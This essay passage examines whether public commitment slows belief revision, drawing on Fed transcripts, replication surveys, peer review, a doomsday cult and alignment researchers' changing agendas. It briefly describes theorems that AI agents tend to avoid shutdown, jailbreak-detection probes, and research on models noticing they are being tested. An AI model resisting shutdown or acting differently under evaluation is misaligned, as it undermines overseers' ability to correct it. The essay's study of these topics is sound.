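Before the change, 56% of members who spoke against a proposal went on to vote for it, and after the change 59% did. The share should have fallen if publication had made members stick to what they had just said. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to switch between the discussion and the vote, but in these counts that is because fewer of them objected. The numbers are small, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

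The counts also cast some doubt on the main finding. Dissenting votes fell by 63% and spoken objections by 44%, although the bank had always published the votes. Something other than the transcripts must have reduced dissenting votes, and it could have reduced spoken objections too. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes after controlling for economic conditions, so their conclusion about speech depends on whether they controlled for the right conditions.

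Swank and colleagues used data that Meade had coded from the transcripts. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) originally reported that voting members voiced disagreement about the rate 28% of the time. A correction reduced this to 11.8%, compared with 19.3% among members without a vote. The counts from Swank and colleagues agree with the corrected figure.

### Where the arguments went

Swank and colleagues suspected that members still disagreed, but now did so outside the official meetings. The committee includes up to seven governors, who work in the same buildings in Washington, and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Spoken objections from governors fell from 17 to 5, while those from presidents fell only from 31 to 22. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the governors discussed policy with Greenspan the day before the official meeting, and that this was a more genuine exchange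 of ideas than the meeting itself. The regional presidents did not attend these discussions.

This would explain why the governors appeared so united. It would also mean that publishing the transcripts made the record less informative without making the governors any less willing to change their minds. Researchers who argue over drafts in private and then post a polished version may leave a similarly misleading record.

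But private meetings do not explain everything. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that their results became stronger when they looked only at the regional presidents. They compared newer members with colleagues who had been at the central bank longer, assuming that newcomers had more of a reputation still to make. This comparison removes effects shared by everyone at a meeting, such as those of a recession.

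At each meeting, members first discussed the economy, for which they had prepared, and then discussed policy more spontaneously. In the economic discussion, newcomers responded to the change by citing more figures and covering more topics, relative to veterans with 20 more years of experience. The gap in figures cited widened by about half the number that an average member had cited before the change. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, because it suggests that newcomers were preparing more thoroughly.

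In the policy discussion, newcomers' statements fell by about a third of the earlier average relative to the same veterans, and their questions fell by about half. They also kept to a narrower set of topics, closer to those of their colleagues. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as conformity. When they repeated the analysis with a false date for the change, October 1990, the pattern did not appear, so it probably did not just continue an older trend.

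The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member talked about to estimate that member's chance of dissenting, and by that measure newcomers became slightly less likely to dissent. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct coding of who had objected, the difference was not significant.

Newcomers nevertheless became more influential, in that the topics they raised better predicted what other members, including Greenspan, talked about later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity hurt. But influencing what others talk about doesn't show that the newcomers were right, and people who ask half as many questions have fewer chances to find out that they are wrong.

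In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) tried to estimate whether members' recommendations improved, using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points from 29% among governors, and by less than half as much among regional presidents. In their model, expecting publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, with gains in recessions and some harm in booms.

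The main reason, according to the model, is that members held back their habitual preference for higher or lower rates to look competent and unbiased. Here an audience made people less attached to a familiar position, as impression management would predict when the audience admires neutrality. The result depends heavily on the model, because the right recommendation had to be inferred from members' behaviour and a set of assumptions.

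None of these studies measured what members privately believed. Hansen and colleagues quote Meyer as writing that a discussion "could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote", which an economist reading the transcript would have counted as no change.

### Psychologists whose findings were retested

The best direct evidence about beliefs comes from McDiarmid (2021), *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, which surveyed 1,096 psychologists about effects from 27 published studies that teams of laboratories were going to repeat. The psychologists read summaries of the original results, then estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. Twelve to 18 months later, they read the new results and gave revised estimates.

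McDiarmid used each person's first estimates to calculate how much a perfect Bayesian would have revised them. The psychologists revised their estimates substantially in the right direction, but not far enough, whether the new results should have raised their confidence or lowered it.

McDiarmid had also asked some of the psychologists in advance how much they would change their beliefs for various replication results, and psychologists generally changed them as much as they had said they would. They had therefore planned to give the evidence too little weight before knowing whether they would like it, which is not quite what one would expect from people defending their beliefs. The wider project found no sign that people changed their beliefs less when they were personally invested in an effect, or that they became more critical of a replication when its result was unwelcome. People with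 more intellectual humility changed their beliefs slightly more.

Ordinary caution may be enough to explain the shortfall. In the experiment with decks of cards, people with nothing to defend also changed their beliefs too little in response to strong evidence, and a replication in many laboratories is strong evidence. The calculation also assumes that the psychologists trusted the replications. Someone who thought a procedure had been badly adapted for other countries would have had good reason to change their beliefs less.

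McDiarmid cites several earlier, less flattering studies in which scientists judged research to be of higher quality when it supported what they already thought. But those studies mostly measured how scientists rated research, and someone can criticize a study's methods and still be persuaded by it.

The finding about personal investment is the most encouraging result so far for anyone worried about researchers who have taken sides, but being invested in a finding is different from having defended it in public. Probably few of the 1,096 participants had built a career on any of the 27 effects, and they gave their estimates to a research team, not to colleagues who might remember their earlier statements. The project is therefore good evidence that psychologists can follow the data on questions in their field, but much weaker evidence about what the effects' best-known advocates would do.

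### Reviewers who had already given a score

Scientists also go on record when they review papers. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply, and can then change the score, but they seldom do. At one large conference in 2016, 9.8% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied. Authors often complain that reviewers are "anchored", meaning they adjust too little from their first score.

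In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues tested this with 108 computer science researchers, most of them PhD students. Each spent half an hour on a video call reviewing a paper the experimenters had invented. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method clearly worked. The others saw the graph frozen on its first frame, where the method had barely helped. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page, and invited them to revise their reviews.

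| Average score | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Without anchoring, reviewers who revised their scores should have ended up where the others started. They did so on the quality of the evaluation, which the graph affected most directly. They closed about three-quarters of the gap in the overall score, and the remainder could easily be due to chance. But the scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected, so the true final gap in the overall score could still have been as large as the first one. The evidence against anchoring therefore comes mainly from the second row.

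Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen graph changed their overall score. But many reviewers would evidently have given the paper the same score with either graph, so they had nothing to correct. The low number of changes therefore doesn't by itself show that the rest were being stubborn.

Two features of the experiment made it easy for reviewers to change their scores. A computer fault had supposedly caused the problem, so nobody had to admit to a mistake. At a real conference, raising a score can mean conceding that one misread the paper. There were also no other reviewers watching. Liu and colleagues left them out on purpose, and suggested that people might defend a first score more if others could see it. The experiment therefore tests whether merely giving a score makes people reluctant to change it, which is closer to writing on the unsigned sheets in the line-judging experiment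 than to posting on a forum. Writing on those sheets did make students more likely to keep their answers, but they saw only other people's answers, whereas the reviewers could see that the result had changed.

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, or at least agree beforehand on what would count as evidence, so both sides commit to a test instead of a conclusion.

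Working with a critic sometimes leads people to revise a view they have published. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income above about $75,000 a year, which became one of the best-known claims in the social sciences. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. He and Kahneman reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and published a joint paper in 2023. They concluded that happiness keeps rising for most people and levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth. Kahneman had therefore endorsed a much narrower version of his original result. He had a Nobel prize and little left to prove, though, so others might find this harder.

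A project on AI risk had less success. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group were specialists in the field, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how they spent weeks discussing the topic and looking for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither side had moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

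Two groups that far apart can both follow Bayes' rule and still barely converge, so commitment need not be the cause here. Suppose they see evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The concerned group should go from 20% to 33% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%, which widens the gap in percentage points. To bring the sceptics up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and few events before 2030 could be that informative.

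The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about how fast things would happen and how bad they would get, which is hard to explain as a refusal to back down. The project did not compare people who had argued their view in public with people who had not. Such a comparison within the project would have been difficult because the two sides also differed in training and in how the institute had found them.

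### When advocates move less than others

Suppose somebody did make the comparison and found that, after a failed replication, psychologists who had publicly defended an effect lowered their confidence in it from 80% to 70%, while others who had also started at 80% dropped to 50%. The defenders treated the result as about 1.7 times as likely if the effect was false as if it was true, and the others treated it as four times as likely. Defending the effect publicly could have caused the difference, but so could several other things.

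The defenders might be better informed. For example, they might have based their 80% confidence on 20 studies, while the others had read only one. McDiarmid points out that people whose beliefs already rest on a lot of evidence need more new evidence to justify a large change.

Selection is harder to deal with. People who defend an effect in print are rarely a random sample of those who believe in it. They may enjoy arguing, or may always have been slow to change their minds. If stubbornness led them to speak publicly, keeping them from doing so would not have made them more flexible. Studies of the Federal Reserve reduce this problem by following the same people before and after the change, but anything else that changed around 1993 could also explain the results.

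The defenders may also sincerely think the replication was a poor test. McDiarmid's project had a useful check for this because it compared people's opinions of the method before and after they learned the result. A defender who objected to the method in advance is probably sincere, but one who approved of it and found flaws only after the effect failed to replicate deserves more suspicion.

A cleaner study would recruit experts who hold a view they haven't yet published, then ask a random half to post it under their names before a relevant result comes out. Everyone would report their confidence anonymously before anyone posts, just before the result, and after it. To separate the effect of publishing from the effect of writing, a third group could write the same post but keep it private. The main obstacle would be recruiting enough experts.

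### The flood that did not come

The most famous story about public commitment comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group of believers around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said she received messages from beings on other planets. According to the messages, a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue the faithful. Some members gave up jobs or possessions. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen when the flood did not come.

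According to the book, members had shown little interest in publicity until then. When the night passed with no saucer and no flood, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world, and members began telephoning newspapers and looking for converts. Festinger and his colleagues attributed this to dissonance. They argued that members had done too much for the belief to abandon it, so they tried to make it feel more credible by persuading others.

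Even on this account, the evidence was thin. The group was tiny, and observers made up a sizeable part of it. There was no comparison group, and the members who waited at the house were already among the most devoted. Most of those who spent the following days away from the group lost their faith. In 1962, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on a larger religious group whose members had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They kept their faith when the attack never came, but didn't try to win converts.

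Thomas Kelly's *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) goes much further, arguing from newly opened archives that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. Members had been seeking converts well before the flood was due. Afterwards, Martin recanted, the group broke up, and the recruiting stopped. Kelly also found that the researchers interfered a great deal. They supplied made-up psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted having "precipitated" the climax of the story.

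If Kelly is right, the case is closer to a counterexample. People who had risked their jobs and reputations on a specific prediction gave it up fairly soon after it failed. The case also can't show how believers behave without a researcher's influence, because the members were following a psychologist's lead at a decisive moment. Dissonance theory has other evidence behind it, but this group isn't evidence that public failure makes believers more certain.

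Martin went on reporting messages from the same beings for decades, under the name Sister Thedra. She seems to have dropped the prediction but kept trusting its source, much as an author might withdraw a failed forecast and still trust the theory behind it.

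## Accounts by alignment researchers who argued in series

Some alignment researchers have described how their views changed after they argued for an agenda in a long public series. Their accounts are closer to a forum author's situation than any laboratory study is, but they are best read like case reports in medicine. They show that such a change can happen, but not how common it is or whether arguing in public caused it.

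### Alex Turner's three agendas

Turner began working on alignment in 2018 as a doctoral student in Oregon. He first studied impact measures, which penalise an AI for actions with large side effects. The rationale is that it might be easier to stop a cleaning robot from doing anything drastic than to specify exactly what a clean room is. Turner's own measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of randomly generated goals. He explained the reasoning behind it in the sequence "Reframing Impact", and in 2020 he showed that the method worked in a fairly complex simulated world as well as in tiny ones.

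In autumn 2019 he began a second line of work, on power-seeking. Researchers had long argued informally that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can achieve very little afterwards. Turner proved a version of this: in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions (rules that score the agent's behavior) make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. The main paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a more general one followed in 2022.

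From February 2022, Turner developed shard theory with Quintin Pope. According to the theory, training gives people and AIs many separate motives, or "shards", instead of a single fixed goal, and each shard is active in certain situations. This undercut the power-seeking papers, which had treated the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner now thought that rewarding a system during training doesn't generally make it pursue reward. He stopped working on both earlier lines of research in June 2022, around when he finished his doctorate.

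### What Turner blamed

In a 2022 retrospective, Turner wrote that he should have dropped impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He thought he had stayed because he was comfortable with familiar problems and enjoyed proving theorems. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, had suggested that he sketch the whole alignment problem from end to end. Turner felt unready and told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation. He also described worrying about upvotes, about winning arguments, and about somebody tearing apart a careless post in the comments. He counted this worry about looking smart as a social mistake and staying too long as a non-social one, and he didn't say that arguing in public had kept him on the wrong agenda.

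Turner's two mistakes may be more closely related than he thought. Commenters can rarely refute a correct proof, so someone who fears criticism has a reason to prefer theorems. If that influenced Turner, his audience affected which problems he chose, which is different from making him cling to a conclusion he had published.

His doctorate could also explain the delay, though he didn't mention it. A thesis needs several years of connected results, and a student who changes subject near the end may not finish.

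Some readers doubted that Turner had made a mistake. One commenter, who had also given up on impact measures, defended the power-seeking work and said the paper was useful for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. Another thought that much of what Turner regretted, such as catching up with more knowledgeable people and deferring to them at first, was a normal part of learning to do research.

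Fear of criticism had a clearer effect on when Turner published. When Pope brought him the ideas behind shard theory, Turner felt within days that they were broadly right. He then noticed that he was not letting himself think so, because believing that alignment could be solved did not seem sceptical enough. He gave the theory about a 5% chance of being a direct and fairly short path to a solution. He thought even that chance deserved other researchers' attention, so he promoted the theory early, although he expected with 95% probability to end up looking a little silly. In the past he would have kept quiet until he could answer every objection.

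He had hidden his hope because he was concerned about how it would look, as impression management theory predicts when an audience admires doubt. The case also shows that a public argument can be a poor guide to its author's confidence. Readers of a long series may assume the author is convinced when the author only thinks the idea is worth a look.

Writing the series could have raised the 5%, just as arguing for a side made the debaters more confident in it. Turner's account doesn't show whether it did. In October 2024 he still called shard theory broadly correct, but he had felt that way since the first few days, and a theory can be broadly correct without leading to a solution.

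### Turner's reflections two years later

By October 2024 Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and he wrote short reflections on each of his agendas. He was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis, but sometimes fantasised about retracting the main power-seeking paper to stop it misleading people about how trained systems behave. Retraction would have been an odd remedy, because the theorems are still correct and he had come to reject only their relevance. The paper was also hard to take back in the everyday sense, because other people were using it to make the case for AI risk.

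His view of impact measures softened. In 2022 he called attainable utility preservation pointless for aligning human-level AI, but in 2024 he thought it might one day help make AI agents check with people before doing anything drastic. Someone who read only the first retrospective would think he had rejected the idea more completely than he eventually did.

Turner also wished he had set out shard theory as a list of separate propositions, because critics could have attacked them more easily and he could have noticed his own errors more easily. According to Kiesler, an explicit statement commits its author more than a vague one. But vague claims are hard to test against evidence, and Turner's regret suggests that the benefit of making errors easier to find could outweigh the stronger commitment.

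Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 because he wanted to have a concrete effect on a fast-moving field and was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little, and that people adopt your ideas after seeing you do something they can't. Turner stopped defending shard theory in posts but still believed it.

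In January 2023 he found that he could change where an AI went in a maze by adding a fixed pattern, now called a steering vector, to its internal activity. After seeing this work in only a few mazes, he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would matter for language models. Later events could contradict this forecast, which was not true of much of shard theory.

### John Wentworth's yearly updates

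Turner mostly reconstructed his reasons afterwards. By contrast, the theorist John Wentworth has reported on the same research plan nearly every year since 2021, so readers can compare what he expected with what he later said happened.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) proposed to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and then to build an AI that learns human values. Most of his work concerns natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. The temperature of a gas is an example. Nobody can track every molecule, and after a short time a few totals, such as the energy and number of molecules, contain everything useful for prediction.

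*The Plan* gave better than even odds of success before AI became dangerous, which Wentworth then expected to happen in about 10 to 15 years. He predicted that alignment would acquire a paradigm, a shared set of questions and tools, within about five years. He also hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions by mid-2022.

A year later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he reported that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". An attempt to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had failed, though a smaller experiment on an image-generating network had gone well. He had still become slightly more optimistic. He explained that he had privately expected the plan to take eight years, and that progress was on or slightly ahead of that schedule. His theoretical work had also gone faster than he expected.

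Both judgments could be right, but readers could check only the missed milestone, which had been public beforehand. Wentworth disclosed the eight-year estimate only when he reported being on schedule. But he volunteered the failure, and he pointed out that theory running ahead of practice can mean the theory is losing touch with reality. Because this warning was public, a commenter could quote it back to him two years later and ask how the practical side had gone since. He answered that it had been about as difficult as he expected.

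He also changed his mind about the goal. A face-to-face conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky led him to reconsider corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, which he had mostly ignored because he doubted it was coherent. Afterwards he thought researchers would have to find out which goals, such as corrigibility or human values, an AI's own concepts can express. His daily work did not change, because he thought understanding abstraction was necessary whichever goal turned out to be best. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) makes this a general policy, under which he treats plans as possible routes and works on obstacles that many of them share.

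This is a sensible way to choose a project when nobody knows which plan will work. It also means that bad news about any one plan gives little reason to change the project. To find out whether the policy is sound, someone would have to test whether so many routes depend on abstraction, or whether his approach can make progress on it.

Around the start of 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three or four months building an image editor based on the theory. They took the easiest shortcut at every stage and didn't really expect it to work the first time. It worked badly, and they later called the project a major mistake because they had learned so little from it.

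A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose they were 70% confident in the theory, and a rushed editor had a 10% chance of working if the theory was right and a 2% chance if it was wrong. A failure should then lower their confidence only to

0.7 × 0.90 / (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 68%

The design was weak because they had chosen a test that the theory would probably fail even if it was true. So keeping nearly all their confidence in the theory after the failure would not have been stubborn.

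At the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that he had largely given up hoping for a paradigm and put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He had taken three years to abandon the forecast, but did so about two years before its deadline. In 2022 he had also given a 40% chance that researchers would converge within one to two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. That period had just ended, and he now thought the field was studying the wrong kind of network. Giving the prediction a date may have made its failure easier to see.

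It is unclear how much he revised his estimate, because going from "better than 50%" to "below 50%" could mean a fall from 51% to 49% or from 80% to 10%. He responded by planning to do more of the work himself, with fewer outside contributors, and estimated that he and Lorell needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track. This looks like escalation, but it can be reasonable if the approach is still the best available.

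*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) reports that the plan "hasn't changed too much" and that the search for the next theoretical foothold continues. In the comments, one reader objected that progress looked small compared with how close Wentworth seemed to think he was. Another thought Wentworth had understood some toy cases slightly better and was mistaking this for getting close to a complete theory. The first critic said they had stopped following the work in detail in mid-2024, a small example of how a long-running series can lose the readers best placed to object.

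### Eleven months with sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind has a mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to understand what happens inside neural networks. In April 2024 the company announced that the team's two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study them further. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that the features will correspond to concepts people understand.

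At first the team measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity with a given number of features. New designs improved this score, but nobody knew what score would make an autoencoder useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), recalled learning little in the first half of 2024.

The team then chose a practical task on which autoencoders ought to do well. The task was to detect harmful requests to a model, even when they were disguised by a "jailbreak", wording designed to get round the model's safeguards. The researchers trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful autoencoder features to respond to harm itself rather than to accidental quirks in the training examples. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that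 takes little compute and uses all of the model's activity at one point in the network.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. In case they had trained the autoencoders on the wrong kind of text, the team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap. They also said the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had used the autoencoders to find and remove quirks in the data that might otherwise have misled the probe.

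Eleven months after the April announcement, the team said it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It added that it was "not committing to giving up", since autoencoders were still useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed direction because of their own experiment alone. Other groups had reported disappointing results on related tasks, and the successes mostly seemed narrow or contrived. A team member later mentioned that colleagues disagreed about how much weight their own experiment deserved. Several weak results can together justify a large change in belief. Someone who was 60% confident that autoencoders would transform the field, and then saw four independent results that were each twice as likely if that was false, should end up about 9% confident. But the results would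 count for much less if all four experiments used autoencoders with the same fixable flaw, and the team said that fixable flaws are hard to tell from fundamental ones.

Negative results may also have been slow to appear in public. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) noted that there were surprisingly few negative results, and that the studies with positive results had compared autoencoders with alternatives of varying quality. Some researchers posted early findings and, a few months later, reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that their results were now "substantially more negative". They corrected themselves much faster than Turner or Wentworth, probably because they could run more experiments.

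By December 2025 the Google DeepMind team was criticising itself more sharply. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admitted to "significant tactical errors" and argued that it would have struggled to reach its conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks. It gave an example from Anthropic, whose researchers wanted to stop a model from noticing that it was being tested. Autoencoders did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

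Smith and colleagues had, in effect, committed to a test instead of a conclusion. But they described their prediction to readers only after the result, so readers have to trust their account of it. They also wrote that they had since thought of reasons why the linear probe might work better on new jailbreaks. A dated post before the experiment would have made it easier to rule out hindsight bias.

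Publicly reversing a view also commits people to the new one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda reported becoming "a big convert to probes", and the December post urges other researchers to adopt the new approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that hardly anyone could have predicted how the most important breakthroughs would be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. If the commenter is right, the team could be abandoning ambitious work too soon. Having already publicly admitted a mistake, the team might find it embarrassing to say in 2027 that its original view was right.

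### Two positions that have held

Anthropic has continued with sparse autoencoders. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls them a valuable tool and introduces a new version. Google DeepMind also found autoencoders good at revealing things researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. The two companies may agree about what the tool does and differ about how much they need it, so Anthropic's continued work doesn't show that public commitment has kept it from changing its view.

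Steven Byrnes has kept to the research agenda he set out in a long series in 2022. He argued that future AI may work like a human brain, with an explicit reward function whose design will largely determine whether the AI is safe. The 2026 reissue, *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, has more on reward functions and continual learning but keeps the central thesis. Byrnes argues that today's language models cannot plan and act independently over long periods, and that recent progress in AI does not remove the risks he described.

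Byrnes's thesis concerns a kind of AI that he thinks nobody has built yet, so success with language models is weak evidence about whether it is true. That success is relevant to whether brain-like AI will arrive first, and therefore to how urgent his agenda is. He could be right to have changed his view very little. Readers will find this hard to judge, because someone who had become too attached to the same thesis could give the same reply, and there may be no direct test for years.

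He has changed what he works on within the agenda while keeping his main belief. *My AGI safety research* (2025) reports that after years of studying how the brain produces compassion and similar drives, he sensed diminishing returns from neuroscience. He planned to spend 2025 applying what he had learned to alignment, and did so.

### Funding, habit or belief

| | What was claimed | What happened next | Time until revision | Reason given |
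|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner, impact measures | Penalising side effects could make AI safer | A new theory made older approaches look worse | About 4 years | Comfort with familiar problems had delayed it |
| Turner, power-seeking | Theorems about optimal behaviour help to explain AI risk | He stopped thinking of reward as an AI's goal | Under 3 years | The same, and later the mistaken assumption |
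| Wentworth | Alignment would have a paradigm in about 5 years | He did not see the field converge | 3 years | He had largely given up hope of it |
| DeepMind team | Sparse autoencoders deserve to be a main goal | They lost to a simpler method on a practical task | 11 months | Several negative results together |
| Byrnes | The reward function will be critical in brain-like AI | Language models improved greatly | Not revised after 4 years | Language models are a different kind of system |

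The times start when each person or team took up or announced the position. They don't measure stubbornness, because the evidence arrived at different times and was much clearer in some cases. The DeepMind team changed course within months of starting to look for practical uses.

Money doesn't explain much of Turner's delay. As a student he looked for a new supervisor who would let him work on AI safety whatever that did to his funding, and he had been ready to risk expulsion to take an internship in the field. Money also doesn't easily explain why Wentworth publicly lowered his odds, since donors might prefer a plan that is going well. DeepMind could pay the same people to study something else, which probably made the change easier, although a company may also prefer cheap monitoring tools to open-ended science. In its posts, the team justifies the change by its research results and its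 hopes for safe AI, and outsiders can't check whether commercial interests played a part.

Habit explains several cases better than public commitment does. Turner blamed something very like habit, and Wentworth has worked on abstraction throughout. The DeepMind team dropped its favourite tool but kept working with the insides of models, which it considers its comparative advantage. Daniel Tan, another researcher who has moved away from mechanistic interpretability, complained that the field often tries to prove that a method is valid when it should be trying to answer a question. People can become attached to a method without defending it in public, because years of practice give them skills that they would partly waste by switching.

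The simplest explanation for Wentworth and Byrnes is that they sincerely believe their positions, and both have given arguments for them. But someone who had talked themselves into a position by writing about it would also sincerely believe it.

One episode in Turner's account looks more like motivated reasoning. After shard theory gave him a new reason for hope, he suddenly felt worse about several older approaches, including his own, although he had no specific new objection to them. He suspected that he had been clinging to them because he didn't want to admit how confused he was. He later added in a comment that he had also come to see problems with the framework behind many of them. Both explanations could be true. If the first is, he couldn't look at the old work honestly until he had a replacement for it, and that would have been so even if he had never posted about it.

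None of these people said that their earlier public statements had made them slow to change. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since people often don't know why they did something. If Bem was right, Turner inferred his motives much as a stranger would, from what he had done. Admitting to comfort is also probably less embarrassing than admitting to defending a view because one had argued for it publicly.

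### Who writes a retrospective

These cases are known because the people involved wrote about themselves. People who never change their minds have no reversal to explain, and those who quietly switch subjects or leave the field may not explain why. A collection of retrospectives would therefore consist mostly of people who revised their views, even if public commitment had kept nearly everyone else from revising theirs.

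The collection would also make revision look faster than it is. A researcher who launched an agenda in 2021 and will take ten years to abandon it cannot have written about abandoning it by 2026. Turner and Wentworth took three or four years, which may be typical only of people who change relatively quickly.

Audiences also affect what the retrospectives contain. LessWrong readers admire people who admit mistakes, and the first comment on Turner's retrospective congratulated him on his progress. This gives writers some incentive to exaggerate their past foolishness and to choose faults they have already overcome. Turner wrote that he had noticed and begun to fix several of his own faults that same spring. His account is unusually frank, but someone writing more privately might have remembered the same years differently.

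Yearly reports written before the outcome is known are less prone to this problem, but few people write them. A reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* remarked that annual reflections by someone working full-time on an approach they felt optimistic about had been "sorely lacking". The writers still choose what to measure, as Wentworth did when he compared his progress with a private estimate.

A researcher could avoid part of the selection problem by starting from the first posts instead of the retrospectives. They could use the forums' archives to list every sequence that proposed an alignment agenda between 2018 and 2022, record what each author predicted, and trace what the author wrote later, if anything. This would show how often authors publicly revise their views, but not whether publishing made them slower to change their minds, because researchers who kept their arguments private left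 much less writing to compare.

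## Publish early or think in private: the argument on alignment forums

A researcher with a half-formed agenda can post it now or keep working on it in private. Posting brings criticism while the agenda is still easy to change, but it also attaches the researcher's name to ideas that may be wrong. Alignment researchers have disagreed for years about which is better. Some who prefer to wait worry about consistency pressure. Others fear that their ideas will help somebody build powerful AI before anyone can make it safe, which is a reason for secrecy even if public commitment doesn't affect beliefs.

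### The warning in "Cached Selves"

*Cached Selves* (Salamon and Rayhawk, 2009) introduced many LessWrong readers to the research on commitment. It argues, much as Bem did, that people go on believing whatever fits what they remember saying and doing, even if they only said it to be polite. Someone who makes small remarks to please a group may end up sharing its views. Salamon and Rayhawk thought they themselves were at risk, because they sometimes said things to engage newcomers or befriend donors, and expected their own beliefs to drift toward what those people wanted to hear.

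Salamon and Rayhawk relied on the $1 and $20 experiment, the ugly driving sign experiment, and a third study by Jonathan Freedman. Freedman told boys aged seven to nine that it was wrong to play with an attractive toy robot, and threatened some of them severely and others mildly. Later, a different researcher told the boys they could play with the robot and left them alone with it. Most of the severely threatened boys played with it, but most of the mildly threatened boys still didn't. Salamon and Rayhawk concluded that consistency affects people's actions as well as their words, and that it doesn't require much thought.

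None of this is strong evidence about research agendas. Freedman's boys had resisted a temptation, and nobody later gave them any reason other than permission to think that playing with robots was fine. The sign experiment didn't measure beliefs, and later studies of the foot-in-the-door effect found much smaller effects. A note added to the post in 2021 says that most priming studies have probably failed to replicate, and that the studies the post cites aren't a reason to adopt its advice. Priming is a different effect, in which something a person has just seen or heard influences their judgment, so the note's reason doesn't apply directly to the three studies. But the note's warning is sound, given how the dissonance experiments have fared since.

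Salamon and Rayhawk's post lists more than a dozen possible strategies without recommending them. The experiments support some better than others.

| Strategy | How it fits the experiments |
|---|---|
| Speak anonymously | It should reduce worry about appearances, but students kept to unsigned answers about as firmly as signed ones |
| Warn people that you often change your mind | It should help if the speaker fears looking inconsistent, but nobody seems to have tested it |
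| Treat things you said for a small reward as if you had said them at gunpoint | Students who had to write an essay shifted as much as those who felt free to refuse |
| Write critiques of your own view | Debaters became overconfident partly because they had prepared only one side |
| Work from the raw data again | It should help people who would otherwise trust an early note more than it deserves |

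The third strategy assumes that people draw conclusions about themselves only from statements they made freely. If self-persuasion causes most of the shift in belief, reminding yourself that you were under pressure won't remove the arguments you thought of while speaking.

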